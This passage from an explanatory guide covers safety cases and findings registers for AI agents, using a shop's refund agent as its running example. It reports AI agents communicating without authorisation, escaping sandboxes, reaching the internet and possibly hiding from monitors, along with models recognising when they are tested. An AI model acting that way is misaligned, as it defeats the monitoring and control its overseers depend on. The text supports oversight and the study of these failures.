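A register lists known gaps, so an empty one could mean that the agent is safe or that nobody looked very hard. A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the people who want to run the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

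On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but the company called that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that a safety case for AI can yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each increase in capability brings new complexity.

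The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes proposed guidelines with thresholds that would block progress if a model too often recognised that it was being tested. The guidelines also include alerts that automatically pause a run, and storage for agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. They cover only RL training, so they would not determine whether a company may deploy an agent.

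OpenAI said in a November post that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The post describes the process but does not include a completed safety case for outsiders to examine. The blogger thezvi wrote in September that full implementation would be far better than current practice, but was unsure it would be enough.

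For the refund agent, a small safety case might claim that a manipulated agent can't cost the shop more than $6,000 in a day. The evidence would be the results of the closing tests for the cap, the token and the settings file. If any of those tests later failed, the shop would know the claim no longer held.

### How tracking fails

People often close findings when a fix has only been promised. For example, an engineer says the new token will go live on Friday, so the reviewer closes the finding on Thursday to keep the report tidy. On Friday an urgent fault delays the token, and no one is tracking the finding any more.

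Deadlines also create pressure to lower severity ratings. Suppose the shop wants the refund agent running before a weekend sale, and a manager proposes lowering the payout-account finding to medium because theft seems unlikely. A rating should change only when new evidence changes the possible harm, and here nothing about the token has changed. When a rating does change, the register should keep the old rating beside the new one. If the manager still wants to launch, they should instead ask the director to accept a critical risk, which the director will probably refuse.

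Dismissing a finding as a false alarm has much the same effect as lowering its severity. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about training environments, which left flawed environments in use for longer. It is tightening the criteria for dismissal. Under OpenAI's August rule for its most serious monitoring alerts, teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

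An acceptance without an end date can become permanent. NASA placed a formal constraint on space shuttle launches in 1985 after finding damage to the seals in the booster rockets. The booster project manager waived it for six flights in a row. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident reported in 1986 that the senior officials responsible for the launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers. A register that showed every waiver to the person approving the launch would at least have made them ask about it.

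When the design changes, someone may close a finding that still applies. If the shop moves to another payment service, somebody may close finding 4 because the old token no longer exists. But the new service's token may also be able to change the payout account. The finding should stay open until a tester has checked the new token against the same criterion.

Other problems never become findings. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI acknowledged in its report that an internal team had noticed agents' unauthorised communication in late May, but that nobody had escalated its significance. That was more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who works with an agent should be able to add an observation to the register without proving that it is serious.

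### Whether reviews become paperwork

A common criticism of reviews is that they reward good documents. Engineers spend time updating dates and attaching screenshots, managers count closed findings, and the agent may be no safer. This criticism is often fair, because a team judged by how many findings it closes has a reason to record small problems and define them narrowly.

Testing the live system is the best answer, because whether a test passes doesn't depend on how well a document is written. Before restarting training in October, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, reached the live internet and communicated across boundaries that should have separated them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. They used previously unknown software flaws, which reviewers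 would have been unlikely to find by reading a list of approved settings.

Live tests have limits as well. After the repairs, OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Difficult routes could still exist, as could easy ones that the monitors would detect.

Outside reviewers can question whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's study of a training mistake in which the scoring system read models' private reasoning. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and argued that AI companies should regularly have outsiders scrutinize their evidence about risk. Redwood has an interest in recommending such reviews because it wants to do more of them, but a published assessment that mostly agrees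 with the company is still more useful to readers than the company's own assurance.

Recording findings also matters more if the record has consequences. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action, from an effective gate, which connects the decision to software that enforces it. Many findings registers are advisory by that standard.

### The refund agent's register

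The shop keeps its register of findings in a spreadsheet. To test whether the register has any effect, the reviewer checks finding 2, which is critical, still open and supposed to block automatic refunds. The agent requests a new refund token and still receives one.

The review's ninth finding is that an open critical finding does not stop the refund agent from using the access that the finding is meant to block. The shop connects the findings register to the program that issues the agent's tokens. That program refuses to issue tokens for blocked access and treats a finding as open once its acceptance expires. Neither the agent nor a finding's owner can close the finding or change its severity.

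To close the finding, a tester adds a critical test finding that blocks refunds, and the agent's next request for a refund token must fail. The tester then has the director accept the test finding for ten minutes, during which the agent must be able to get a token. When the acceptance ends, any token the agent received must stop working and new requests must fail.
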